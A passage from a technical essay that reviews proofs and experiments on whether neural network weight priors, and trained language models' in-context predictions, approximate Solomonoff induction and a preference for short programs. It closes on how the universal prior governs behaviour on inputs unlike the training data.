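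The optimizer also matters, even when the network and its prior stay the same. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam and similar methods often generalize worse than SGD because they partly undo the uneven map from weights to functions that gives simple functions their advantage. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues don't clearly show this effect. Adagrad, which is similar to Adam, had an average error of 1.53% on the digits, lower than SGD's 1.88%, although it had trained for longer after fitting the data.

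Hubinger could answer that the relevant simplicity preference is that of the whole training procedure, not of random weights alone. Gradient descent might then do better on 30 images because it favours simple functions more strongly than random draws do. This is possible, but the experiments that compared the two on small training sets don't settle the question, because they measured accuracy and not the complexity of the functions. Without a separate measurement of complexity, the claim that better generalization comes from a stronger simplicity preference can't be falsified.

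He also suggested that larger networks can run algorithms that need more computation. Recognizing digits and clothes from a few hundred examples is a poor test of that, because it probably doesn't require many sequential steps. A better test would use problems whose shortest programs take many steps, and compare trained networks with random networks that fit the data as depth increases.

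## Can a prior over network weights be proved close to a prior over programs?

Sampling experiments cover only small networks and functions that come up often, so they can't show whether random weights favour every function with a short program, but a proof could. Lucius Bushnaq (2025) took the most direct approach in *From SLT to AIT*. He derived an error bound for neural networks by the same steps that give Solomonoff's bound for programs, then asked what else would have to be true for the two kinds of learner to be nearly equivalent.

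### The same bound for programs and for weights

Bushnaq starts with programs that label inputs. In each round, the learner sees an input, gives a probability that its label is 1, and then sees the label. Its programs are all the bit strings of one fixed length, and each has the same prior probability. Short programs still get the most weight, as in Hubinger's count of bit strings. Each program also has a limit on its memory and running time, which makes the learner computable, though it would have to run an astronomical number of programs. For every program p that runs within the limits,

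learner's total loss ≤ length of p + total loss of p

Changing the machine adds the length of an interpreter, provided the new machine has somewhat more time and memory. The proof doesn't depend on where the inputs come from, so they need not be independent, and their source can change halfway through.

For networks, Bushnaq replaces the list of programs with a continuous range of weight settings. Each weight starts with a uniform prior over some interval, and the learner updates by Bayes' rule. Take any weight setting w* as a rival, and any tolerance ε. Another setting matches w* if, for every possible input and either label, the logarithms of the probabilities that the two settings give differ by at most ε. Let V be the share of all settings that match. Then over N labels,

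learner's total loss ≤ log(1/V) + Nε + total loss of w*

The term log(1/V) takes the place of program length. If the matching settings fill 1/1,024 of the space, for example, it is ten bits. The proof has four steps:

1. Because the learner updates by Bayes' rule, the probability it gives to the whole series of labels is an average, over all weight settings, of the probability that each setting gives.
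2. Leaving out every setting that doesn't match w* can only lower this average.
3. A matching setting gives each label at least 2^-ε times the probability that w* gives it, so it gives all N labels at least 2^(-Nε) times the probability that w* does.
4. The matching settings have a share V of the average, so the average is at least V × 2^(-Nε) times the probability from w*. Taking −log of both sides gives the bound.

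This is the domination argument again, with a volume in place of 2^-K.

In an invented example, a network has 1,000 weights, each between −1 and 1. A good predictor depends on only 50 of them, and the other 950 have no effect. A setting of the weights matches the predictor to within ε whenever each of the 50 is within ε of its proper value. Each of the 50 falls in its range with probability ε, so V = ε^50 and log(1/V) = 50 log(1/ε). The table gives the limit on the learner's excess loss over the good predictor.

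| Tolerance ε | log(1/V) | Limit for 10,000 labels | Limit for 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 166 bits | 1,166 bits | 100,166 bits |
| 0.01 | 332 bits | 432 bits | 10,332 bits |
| 0.001 | 498 bits | 508 bits | 1,498 bits |
| 0.0001 | 664 bits | 665 bits | 764 bits |
| 0.00001 | 830 bits | 831 bits | 840 bits |

We can use the tolerance that gives the lowest bound, and this tolerance gets smaller as the amount of data grows. The 950 idle weights add nothing to the bound, so it would be the same for a network with a million idle weights.

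### What singular learning theory measures

In this example, each halving of the tolerance adds 50 bits to log(1/V). Singular learning theory, the "SLT" in Bushnaq's title, studies a closely related rate. It is a theory of Bayesian learning for models such as neural networks, in which many weight settings can compute the same function. It measures error by how far a network's probabilities are from the true ones, on average over the source of the training data. As the allowed average error ε shrinks, so does the share of settings that meet it, and the logarithm of one over that share grows like λ log(1/ε), where λ is the learning coefficient.

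The average error typically grows with the square of a weight's distance from its best value, so cutting the allowed error to a quarter halves the range of each weight that matters. With 50 such weights, λ is 25. If all 1,000 weights mattered, λ would be 500. In simple cases like these, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of weights that matter. For large datasets, it determines how much loss a Bayesian learner incurs before it learns those weights.

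The main theorems of singular learning theory assume that all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. Bushnaq illustrates the problem with a classifier trained on pictures of animals outdoors. An average over outdoor pictures doesn't distinguish weights that also work indoors from weights that fail there. His own quantity therefore uses the largest discrepancy over all inputs instead of the average. If we know that some inputs will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, we can exclude them and get a tighter bound.

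Fewer settings pass this stricter test, so when w* gives the true probabilities, log(1/V) can only be larger than its counterpart in singular learning theory. Bushnaq suggests the opposite at one point, which looks like a mistake. He doesn't know how much larger log(1/V) is in real networks, or whether the sampling methods researchers use to estimate λ would work for it.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that a change of source will be harmless. Suppose that ten of the 50 weights affect only indoor pictures. Training on outdoor pictures leaves those ten at their prior distribution, and with a tolerance of 0.001, the bound allows about 100 bits of excess loss after the switch to indoor pictures. The learner recovers only because it keeps receiving correct labels for the indoor pictures, and a network with fixed weights receives none.

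### Can networks and programs imitate each other?

Bushnaq's bound holds for any family of functions with adjustable numbers, including polynomials, so it can't show by itself that volumes in weight space follow program length. He states two conjectures that together would show this:

- *Programs can match networks.* A learner that averages over programs loses at most log(1/V) bits more than any network w*, plus the length of a program that describes the network's architecture, plus small terms for rounding.
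- *Networks can match programs.* A learner that averages over weight settings loses at most the length of p more than any program p, plus a fixed cost for simulating the reference machine inside the network, plus a small term for the tolerance.

If both were true, switching from programs to networks would be almost like switching from one programming language to another.

Bushnaq thinks programs can probably match networks, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network to any precision. A program can contain the code for the architecture and read the weights from the bits that follow. The share of bit strings that encode weights implementing a given function is then about V, so a function implemented by much of weight space also has a short description.

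The claim that networks can match programs requires every short program to fill a large share of weight space, and Bushnaq thinks this is false for most architectures. Many of them can't run arbitrary programs at all. He had hoped the claim would hold for any architecture that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, such as recurrent networks, or transformers that write out intermediate steps. Such architectures are becoming more common, as Ebtekar and colleagues note that reasoning modes are moving the leading models towards general forms of computation. But Bushnaq couldn't prove the claim even for transformers that reason in steps.

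The unused weights are the difficulty, because a network normally uses all its weights on every input, whereas a computer ignores any bits after the end of a program. The example simply assumed that 950 weights were idle. In a real network, other weights must prevent the idle ones from disturbing the calculation, whatever values the idle ones take, and those other weights need suitable values themselves. Each of Bushnaq's attempts to arrange this multiplied the length of p by a factor greater than 1.

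A factor like that would make forecasts unreliable. Suppose it is 2, and that programs of 100 and 150 bits both fit the data. The universal prior gives the shorter one 2^50 times as much weight. The network bound would guarantee the shorter one a share of only about 2^-200, while the longer one could have a share near 2^-150, so the network might give the longer one 2^50 times as much weight. A fixed number of extra bits is less harmful, because it can't reverse the preference once the programs' lengths differ by more than that number.

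### Narrow networks inside wide ones

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved a result of this kind for narrow networks, a limited class of short descriptions, instead of short programs. They assume that a narrow network, the teacher, produces all the correct labels. The learner draws random weights for a wider network of the same depth, the student, until the student fits every training example. Each of the student's weights takes one of Q allowed values, including zero, with equal probability.

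Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the teacher's function. To get an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

number of examples = (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

This learner uses guess-and-check, and the formula follows from the limited number of guesses, as in the previous section. The new part of the proof is a lower bound on p. A wide student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's units and the spare units don't influence them, so we can bound p by counting the weights that need particular values.

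In a plain network, every connection from a spare unit to a copied unit must be zero. Many practical networks also give each unit its own scaling factor. If a spare unit's scaling factor and offset are both zero, the unit is switched off and all its connections can take any value.

The table applies the formulas to a teacher with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and one output. The student's hidden layers have 1,000 units each, and every weight takes one of four values. The last column gives the number of examples that guarantees an error below 10% with 95% confidence.

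| What has to be right | Number of weights | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight in the student | 1,103,001 | 15.3 million |
| Enough of a plain student to copy the teacher | 12,021 | 167,000 |
| Enough of a student with scaling factors | 5,112 | 71,000 |
| The teacher's own weights | 1,131 | 16,000 |

A uniform prior over the student's weights thus favours functions that a narrow network can compute, even though nobody built in that preference. But 3,960 of the 5,112 numbers in the third row serve only to switch off spare units, a penalty that troubled Bushnaq. Longer padding adds no penalty on a universal machine, but here the penalty grows with the size of the student. With hidden layers of 10,000 units, the total rises to 41,112.

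Buzaglo and colleagues also calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their formula to account for real image classifiers. For ResNet-50, a standard network with an error of about 25% on the ImageNet photo collection, the teacher could have at most about 159,000 two-bit weights, or 40 kilobytes, and would have to label every picture correctly. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists, and ordinary training might be unable to find it if it did. Their version for imperfect teachers needs many more examples, because the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

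The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues concerns weights drawn at random, not weights found by gradient descent. It implies that, as the training set grows, an exponentially shrinking share of the weight settings that fit it have high error on new data. Gradient descent could still find one of these high-error settings, and Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when it does.

They also point out that the argument depends on drawing a setting at random. It would not help a learner that looked for the single most probable weight setting, because under a uniform prior all settings are equally probable and only the total probabilities of functions differ. A method that selects one setting needs an explicit preference among settings, which in practice is usually for small weights.

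### Weight size and circuit size

Engineers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If the smallest weights that fit the data always computed a function with a short description, weight decay would push training towards simple functions even if those functions didn't occupy a larger volume of weight space.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates a measure of weight size to the size of circuits, which are fixed arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates. The complexity of a function is the number of gates needed to approximate it to a given accuracy. The networks are residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. The weight measure is roughly the sum of the sizes of all the weights, each multiplied by how strongly it affects the output. When this sum is small, one can delete most of the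 connections with little effect and turn what remains into a small circuit. Conversely, Jacot shows how to build small circuits into a network whose measure is also small.

Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, even ignoring constants and some smaller terms, so a thousand gates could become a million. By Jacot's count of possible circuits, specifying a thousand gates takes at most about 21,500 bits, and specifying a million takes at most about 41 million. Under an Occam bound, the same guarantee would then require roughly 1,900 times as many examples. The increase in gates is much smaller for functions built from a series of smooth steps, and Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only when the intermediate steps are very irregular.

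Jacot reports that no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit that fits some data does much better than brute force. A result about functions that are hard to approximate gives some hope that neural networks can do better. For these functions, the number of gates needed grows faster than 1/ε² as the error ε shrinks. In that regime, a weighted average of functions with small circuits also has a fairly small circuit, because it can be built from many rough approximations of them and a few accurate ones. The set of such functions is therefore nearly convex, and gradient methods can reach the best solution to a convex problem without getting stuck.

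Jacot has not proved that training does so. The measure in the theorem is hard to differentiate, and a simpler version that would suit gradient descent lacks the two-sided bound. Jacot states finding one measure with both properties as a goal for future work. Ordinary training minimizes neither measure, since weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights regardless of their effect on the output.

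Even a perfect result about circuits would not show that a prior over network weights is close to the universal prior. A circuit has no loops, so a short program that runs for a billion steps may need an enormous circuit. For data produced by such programs, favoring small circuits can lead to very different predictions from favoring short programs.

### Weight size and program length

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* gets from circuits to programs by adding a loop. Its theorem considers all the networks that compute a function f and takes the one with the smallest weights. Add up the p-th powers of the sizes of its weights, for some fixed p of at least 1, and divide by δ^p, where δ is the smallest nonzero size a weight can have. The result is approximately

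K(f) / log K(f)

and the ratio of the two quantities tends to 1 as K(f) goes to infinity. If every nonzero weight has size δ, the left side is just the number of nonzero weights. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The network is a transformer that applies one block over and over, for as many steps as it needs, and gains one position of working memory at each step.
- Every weight is a multiple of δ and no larger than a fixed maximum, while the calculations in between use exact fractions.
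- Each attention head looks only at the position with the highest score, instead of spreading its attention as most transformers do.
- The network can be of any size, and the function must give an answer for every input.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. If n weights are nonzero, a program can list them, using about log n bits for each one's position. The other half stores a program in a network as the pattern of zero and nonzero entries in a large square matrix. A small circuit reads the pattern, and the rest of the network simulates a universal machine that runs the program. The position of each nonzero weight encodes about log K bits, which is why K is divided by its logarithm.

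The approximation is poor at practical sizes. For a program of a million bits, K / log K is about 50,000, but the matrix in the proof needs about 375,000 nonzero weights, and the circuit that reads it needs more. For programs shorter than 65,536 bits, the matrix has fewer entries than the program has bits, so the construction doesn't work. A better construction might work, but the current theorem gives no information about programs as short as the 300-bit addition program.

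The paper concludes that training with weight decay would compress data almost as well as the best possible two-part description, provided training finds the global optimum and the strength of the decay suits the difficulty of the task. "Almost as well" again means that the ratio tends to 1. The gap in bits can keep growing, and an excess of 1% on a million-bit description is 10,000 bits. Li and colleagues showed for sequence prediction that a tolerance of a fixed percentage doesn't guarantee success. The theorem also doesn't support a forecast that depends on one program being 50 bits shorter than another.

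There is also no proof that training finds the global optimum. The paper does not cover training dynamics and lists this as a limitation. In addition, ordinary weight decay makes weights small but not exactly zero, whereas almost all the weights in the proof's networks are zero.

The same paper found that the result probably doesn't extend from the smallest weights to the whole prior. Suppose we draw every weight independently from one distribution and let the network grow without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small total weight goes to zero. The paper leaves open whether such priors could favour short programs in some other way. If the expected number of nonzero weights stays finite, they are scattered so thinly that almost no network produces any output.

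We can't fix this by basing the prior directly on weight size. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and a prior that falls exponentially with weight size would give each of them a probability of about β^(−K / log K) for some constant β. For large K, the number of functions grows faster than the probability of each one falls, so the probabilities add up to infinity whatever β is. For programs, Levin's coding theorem shows that the length of the shortest program nearly determines the total probability of all programs with the same output. These results suggest that, for networks, the smallest norm that implements a function may not similarly determine the total volume of weights that implement it.

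### Does training search for programs?

Some researchers accept that the proofs are incomplete but think the conclusion is right. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) argues that deep learning works because it searches for simple algorithms made of reusable parts, and describes this view as common but rarely written down.

The clearest evidence comes from a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. Trained on about 30% of the possible pairs, it soon memorized them but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers examined the weights and found that the network now represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles using trigonometric identities. Weight decay seems to have driven the change, since the memorized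 answers already fitted the training data.

In InceptionV1, a much larger image classifier, researchers found a unit that responds to dog heads and draws on units that respond to eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The network uses the same edge detectors to recognize many categories. Furman compares this with the way programs break a problem into small steps and reuse them.

These examples show that networks can learn algorithms, but not that they learn the shortest ones. In an ordinary programming language, adding and taking a remainder fits on one short line, without trigonometry. The trigonometric method may be compact for a transformer, but that brings back the question of which language to measure simplicity in. Furman concedes that the evidence doesn't establish a consistent bias towards simplicity, and that such clean results are rare.

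In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that it amounted to calling programs fancy curves. Furman replied that the point was the reverse, that deep learning looks like generic curve fitting but is really doing something like Solomonoff induction. The reader also objected to the name "program synthesis" because it already refers to an established field. Methods in that field also build in assumptions about the problem, so the reader found Furman's contrast with narrower kinds of learning unclear. Furman kept the term because gradient descent seems to construct a program instead of checking candidates from a list.

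The essay identifies two larger problems. First, programs are discrete and weights are continuous, so one network can change smoothly into another with no point where the program switches. Second, nobody has explained how small local steps could find good programs when every known form of Solomonoff induction takes exponential time or longer. Furman expects the parameter-function map to explain most of this, because networks learn reasonably well with many different optimizers. But the map determines both how much of weight space a function fills and how the loss slopes towards it, and a function can fill a lot of that space without any slope leading to it.

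Kaarel Hänni pressed this point against Bushnaq in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, where the two of them and Dmitry Vaintrob discuss an earlier, informal version of Bushnaq's idea. Hänni regards updating a prior over weights and training by gradient descent as different learning algorithms, and sees no good evidence either way on whether the Bayesian one would generalize as well as deep learning does.

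Hänni also doubts the step from programs to networks. Networks resemble circuits more than programs, so the argument works only if a uniform prior over circuits behaves like a preference for small ones. Nobody had worked out when this happens, and the preference might hold only up to some maximum circuit size. Someone would then have to connect random weights to random circuits.

Such a proof must not imply that every network generalizes well, because Hänni expects most combinations of architecture and prior to generalize badly. One likely example is an infinitely wide network learning a function of binary digits. Based on a rough calculation that Hänni warns could be wrong, its learning is more like fitting a polynomial than choosing a small circuit, perhaps because it never learns useful intermediate quantities.

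Parity shows how far volume and training can diverge. Suppose each input has 100 binary digits and its label is the parity of a hidden set of 50 of them. Naming the set takes at most 100 bits, and linear algebra can find it from a little over 100 examples. A network with one hidden layer of 50 units can compute the function. Buzaglo and colleagues' formula therefore implies that about 390,000 examples would be enough for random draws of a student with 1,000 hidden units, scaling factors and one-byte weights to reach an error below 10%, if it were possible to make enough draws.

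Gradient descent gets almost no useful signal on this problem, because the parity of any wrong set agrees with the correct labels on exactly half of all inputs. A set that is wrong by one digit therefore has the same error as any other wrong set. Vaintrob says that this kind of training provably cannot find the most efficient solution, and Bushnaq agreed that what training can find matters as well as what the prior favours. Vaintrob adds that a network which had already learned language and logic could solve the problem in a less direct way. What a network has already learned may therefore affect which short programs it can learn next.

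## Do large language models predict as Solomonoff induction would?

So far, the learner has been the training procedure, which changes a network's weights to fit its data. But a trained language model can also learn from its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists a few words, each followed by its reversed spelling, a good model will reverse the next word too. This raises the separate question of whether a trained model's predictions from a prompt roughly match those Solomonoff induction would make from the same text.

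The two questions can have different answers. Training might favour short programs and still produce a network, such as an image classifier, that can't learn new patterns from a prompt. Suitable training data might also teach a network to predict as Solomonoff induction does, even if the training process did not especially favour short programs.

### Learning Bayes' rule by predicting symbols

Suppose we train a network on sequences, half from a program that prints only zeros and half from a fair coin. The network minimizes its log loss by assigning each possible next symbol a probability equal to how often it follows the symbols so far. The program always opens with 000 and the coin does so one time in eight, so eight in nine of the sequences that open this way come from the program. Another 0 follows in 17 of 18 such sequences, so the best prediction is a 94% probability of 0. Bayes' rule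 gives the same number, although nobody built the rule into the network.

The same reasoning applies to any collection of sources. If the sources are programs made of random bits, Solomonoff induction gives the predictions with the lowest average loss. Grau-Moya and colleagues used this idea to train networks to imitate Solomonoff induction.

They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, change the number in the current cell, loop, or print. Brackets mark the loops, and the interpreter skips unmatched ones, so every string of instructions is a valid program. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, used up to 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The networks received only the output and predicted it symbol by symbol.

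These limits make it possible to generate the data, but they replace the universal prior with a bounded one that leaves out long and slow programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the frequencies in the samples converge to the bounded prior as the number of samples grows, and to the universal prior if the limits also grow without bound. A network trained on the samples converges to the same prior if it can represent that prior and training finds the right weights. The researchers call these assumptions "unrealistic" and say that the conclusion follows from them "tautologically". The theorem therefore shows that the samples approximate the right distribution, but not that a network trained on them will learn it.

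The experiments compared transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with four kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence while updating an internal memory. They tested each in three sizes, and larger networks generally predicted better. On a simpler class of sources, where the best Bayesian predictions can be computed, the largest transformers and the largest LSTMs (a widely used recurrent design) matched or nearly matched those predictions.

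Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for sequences generated by random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the ideal loss from the length of each sequence's program, after removing redundant instructions. All the networks beat this bound. But many programs can print the same sequence, so the ideal loss may be far below the bound, and beating it doesn't show that a network is close to the ideal.

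Transformers trained only on program outputs became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers had a clearer weakness with longer sequences. Solomonoff's guarantee holds for sequences of any length, but in the tests on the simpler sources, transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did badly on sequences of 1,024, while LSTMs coped better.

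A transformer can also learn to run programs. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on random programs in a simplified but universal language. With a scaffold that keeps the working within a limited amount of text, it correctly ran human-written programs, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic problems. But running a program given in the prompt is a different skill from Solomonoff induction, which infers from the output which programs could have produced it.

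### Which random programs?

Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues made some instructions more likely than others, which raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They also proved that the resulting prior is still universal, as Sterkenburg had proved for programs generated by biased coin flips.

The choice of programs makes a large practical difference. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let one transformer, the generator, write programs while another, the learner, predicted their output. Both started with random weights. The researchers rewarded the generator for programs that would push the learner's weights along their recent path, because rewarding output that was hard to predict would have encouraged it to print random bytes. The aim was to favour patterns the learner had not yet mastered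 but that built on what it had learned.

They compared this learner with networks trained on programs from a fixed universal prior. None of them trained on natural data, though the researchers used some text and DNA to choose training settings. As computing power increased, the self-play learner's loss on text, images and sound fell steadily, while the fixed-prior networks' loss fell much more slowly. The self-play learner also reversed strings and recalled paired items almost perfectly after enough examples in the prompt. When it had to infer addition from examples, it first copied earlier bytes, then its predictions became less certain. After about four examples it began to predict the low-order bits correctly, and by eight it was predicting the high-order bits correctly too. The fixed-prior networks showed little in-context learning.

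The fixed prior gives some weight to every useful pattern, though sometimes very little. Among 164 million programs drawn from it, the researchers found arithmetic sequences but no geometric, Fibonacci, quadratic or cubic ones. The self-play generator had produced all of these by round 512. If that generator gives every program some weight, its outputs also follow a universal prior, but on a machine where these sequences have shorter programs. One network therefore learned in context while the other hardly did because of how much weight each program received, not because of universality.

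A prior designed for one kind of data can predict that kind even better. Networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained on strings from random grammars beat the self-play learner on text and code, but lost to it on images, music and speech. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) also uses a targeted prior. It trains a transformer on synthetic data that share some statistics with text but none of its content or syntax, then tests whether the transformer can learn natural language from the prompt alone. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) instead describes an ideal learner that has a prior over universal priors and would learn from data which one to use, though this learner is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction.

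Cowsik and colleagues worked with networks of fewer than 25 million weights and don't know whether the results hold for larger ones. They also note that a network cannot learn facts about a particular world from random programs.

### Good on average, bad on rare tasks

A real network never reaches the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds if a predictor's total log loss on a sequence, averaged over tasks from the training prior, exceeds the minimum by η bits.

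On average over the same tasks, little is lost. The total squared error of the predictions rises by at most about 0.69η. On a single task the damage can be enormous. For a task whose shortest program has K bits, Solomonoff induction's total squared error is at most proportional to K, but the approximate predictor's can be of the order of

K + η × 2^K

Li and Teng prove that this cannot be improved, using sequences with a rare opening. Suppose an opening has a probability of one in a million under the prior, and we change the ideal predictor to give 0 and 1 equal probability for the 10,000 rounds after it. This adds at most one bit of loss per round, but only one sequence in a million is affected, so the average total loss rises by at most 0.01 bits, even though the predictor does no better than chance for 10,000 rounds on sequences with that opening.

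A further theorem covers tests that draw tasks from a different prior than training did. Suppose the test prior gives no task more than C times its weight in training. Averaged over the test tasks, the total squared error then exceeds that of the ideal predictor by at most

0.69 × (√(log C) + √(Cη))²

The table gives this limit for η = 0.01 bits. For comparison, giving equal probabilities to 0 and 1 when the next bit is certain adds 0.5 to the squared error.

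| Largest increase in a task's weight, C | Limit on extra squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
| 1 million | 7,600 |

A developer can protect an important but rare family of tasks by adding examples of it to the training data. If 1% of the training sequences come from that family, C is 100, however rare the family was before, and the limit is about 9.

Changing the reference machine also changes the prior over tasks. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, C can be as large as 4^c, which is about 10^12 for c = 20. For two ordinary programming languages, c is usually much larger than that. Exact Solomonoff induction would lose at most about c bits more, but a network that only approximates it on one machine has almost no guarantee on tasks typical of the other.

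These limits describe the worst way a given average error could be spread over tasks, but a network's errors may be spread much more evenly. The theorems also assume that test sequences are no longer than training sequences, so they don't cover the failures on longer sequences that Grau-Moya and colleagues found.

### Turning a language model into a program

Ordinary language models learn from text that people wrote, not from the output of random programs. Wan and Mei nevertheless claim to prove, in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), that training such a model approximates the universal prior and that the model's next-word predictions approximate Solomonoff induction.

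Their proof uses arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a compressor. The compressed file is about as long as the predictor's total log loss on the text. For a text x, Wan and Mei construct programs that contain the compressed file, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed from which the model continues the text. They build the model's parameters into the reference machine, so the parameters add nothing to the programs' length. M̄(x) is the combined weight of the programs for all seeds. These are only some of the programs whose output begins with x, so M̄(x) is at most M(x). A model with a lower loss compresses the text further, which raises M̄(x).

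This construction works for any computable predictor. If we replace the language model with one that gives every word the same probability, the compressed files become very long and M̄(x) becomes tiny, but M̄(x) is still at most M(x). The result is therefore close to the objection that every computable method counts as an approximation on some machine. Building in the weights also leaves them out of the program's length. For a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, storing them uncompressed in the program would add 128 billion bits.

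A lower bound on M also does little to constrain its predictions, which are ratios of M's values. Suppose M(x0) is 0.02 and M(x1) is 0.08, so Solomonoff induction assigns probability 80% to a 1. Lower bounds of 0.01 and 0.001 would both be correct, but a predictor based on them would assign probability 91% to a 0. Wan and Mei show that M̄ leads back to the language model's predictions, from which they built it. To connect those predictions to Solomonoff induction, they have to assume that M̄ is close to M.

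They also tested ways of choosing examples for a prompt. Examples whose correct label the model had given a low probability led to better results than examples whose correct label it had given a high probability, in all 12 combinations of four models and three classification tasks. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. But many theories of learning would predict that models learn more from surprising examples than from obvious ones, so the result doesn't specifically support a link with Solomonoff induction.

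### Twenty-six models and three digits

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) state the opposite conclusion in their title, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They tested 26 versions of language models, with up to 35 billion weights, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2.

The benchmark was a simple predictor, the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which uses only how often each digit has appeared so far, much as Laplace's rule does. A mixture that gives this predictor 10% of its weight can, by domination, never trail it by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, every model trailed it by more than that on the model's worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the bound settled at about 7 to 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further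 behind.

The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the 10% weight that Zenil and colleagues chose, so it doesn't test Solomonoff induction in general. On an ordinary reference machine, a program for the same predictor might well take more than 13 bits, so Solomonoff induction could trail the predictor by more than the three models whose gaps settled and still meet the guarantee. A gap that grew forever would violate domination on every machine, but 256 digits are too few to show that a gap grows forever.

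The worst results are harder to reconcile with Solomonoff induction. A model that trails by 128 bits after 24 digits has lost over five bits per digit, while guessing at random loses only 1.6. A program that stores 24 such digits verbatim needs about 38 bits for the digits, plus some overhead. On a machine where that overhead is a few dozen bits, Solomonoff induction could not lose 128 bits on them.

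Zenil and colleagues also checked whether each model behaved like some mixture of 177,591 simple programs, which print a constant, repeat a short block, or compute each digit from the one or two before it. They rejected that hypothesis in 80 of 91 tests. But Solomonoff induction would fail too, because it also gives weight to programs outside the list.

The tests also did not show that larger models come closer to a mixture that favours short programs. On one measure, larger models seemed to come closer to it in one family and move away from it in another. When the researchers put spaces between the digits, the improvement in the first family disappeared for models with up to 9 billion weights. They therefore limit their conclusions to one way of presenting the digits. They also treat leading systems such as Fable and Astra separately, which they regard as combining language models with explicit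 symbolic computation.

### Where the preference for short programs comes from

Zenil and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on these measurements. Log loss is lowest when a model's predictions match the frequencies in its training data. The formula for log loss doesn't include programs or their lengths, and extra computing power only helps find the same minimum more accurately. Any preference for short programs must therefore come from elsewhere, such as the architecture or the choice of training data. In the experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues, the data came from a generator that favoured short programs.

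This is correct about the loss, but it doesn't show that trained models fail to approximate Solomonoff induction. The loss formula doesn't contain Bayes' rule either, yet minimizing it leads to Bayesian predictions in the example with zeros and coin tosses. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn a similar procedure for programs. A preference might also come from the way weight settings map to functions.

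One of their own experiments suggests that considering the right programs can matter more than favouring the short ones. Several predictors were given 16 bits from a simple rule and had to predict the next 64. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits got 54% right. A mixture over 11,250 candidate rules got 65% when it weighted them by program length, but 75% when it gave equal weight to every rule that fitted. The transformer had no earlier training, so its result is weak evidence about a language model trained on a large amount of text.

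Training data can't fully explain the preference, even if they come directly from the universal prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million sequences, but 17 symbols can form about 410 million different seven-symbol openings. A network could match the frequencies after every opening in its training data and still predict anything after a new one. Ebtekar and colleagues make the general argument that past learning problems cannot by themselves determine what a learner should expect from the next. Here each sampled program is a past problem, and an unfamiliar prompt is the next one.

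The convergence theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming unlimited data. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the networks' own biases become important when data are finite, but they leave the theory of those biases out of their paper.

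## What does the universal prior say about behaviour on inputs unlike the training data?

Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they give the data different probabilities. Suppose two programs give the same answers on every training example, and a learner starts out giving one of them a thousand times the weight of the other. The ratio will be the same after training. If the programs disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, the prior alone determines which one the learner favours, and the universal prior gives more weight to the shorter one.

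The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar point about natural selection, which *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* discusses. In a pond where small black dots in the air are nearly always flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch equally many flies, so selection can't favour either. Fodor took this as an objection to Darwin. Belrose and Pope answer that the frog has no precise inner goal for selection to shape correctly, and that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That is a fair answer about ponds, but it doesn't help predict what the frog will do in a laboratory where the dots are lead pellets.

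### Acting as f, then as g

Suppose each step of the data is one bit, and a 300-bit program f has fitted the data perfectly. A rival program behaves like f until step 1,000,000 and then like a 50-bit program g. The rival contains f, g and the step number. An arbitrary number of that size takes about 20 bits to write down, so the rival is about 70 bits longer than f, ignoring a few bits for the instruction to switch. The table compares f with this rival and with a program that tosses a coin at every step.

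| Steps seen, all fitting f | Odds of f against coin tossing | Odds of f against the switching program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2^300 | 2^70 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 2^700 to 1 | 2^70 to 1 |
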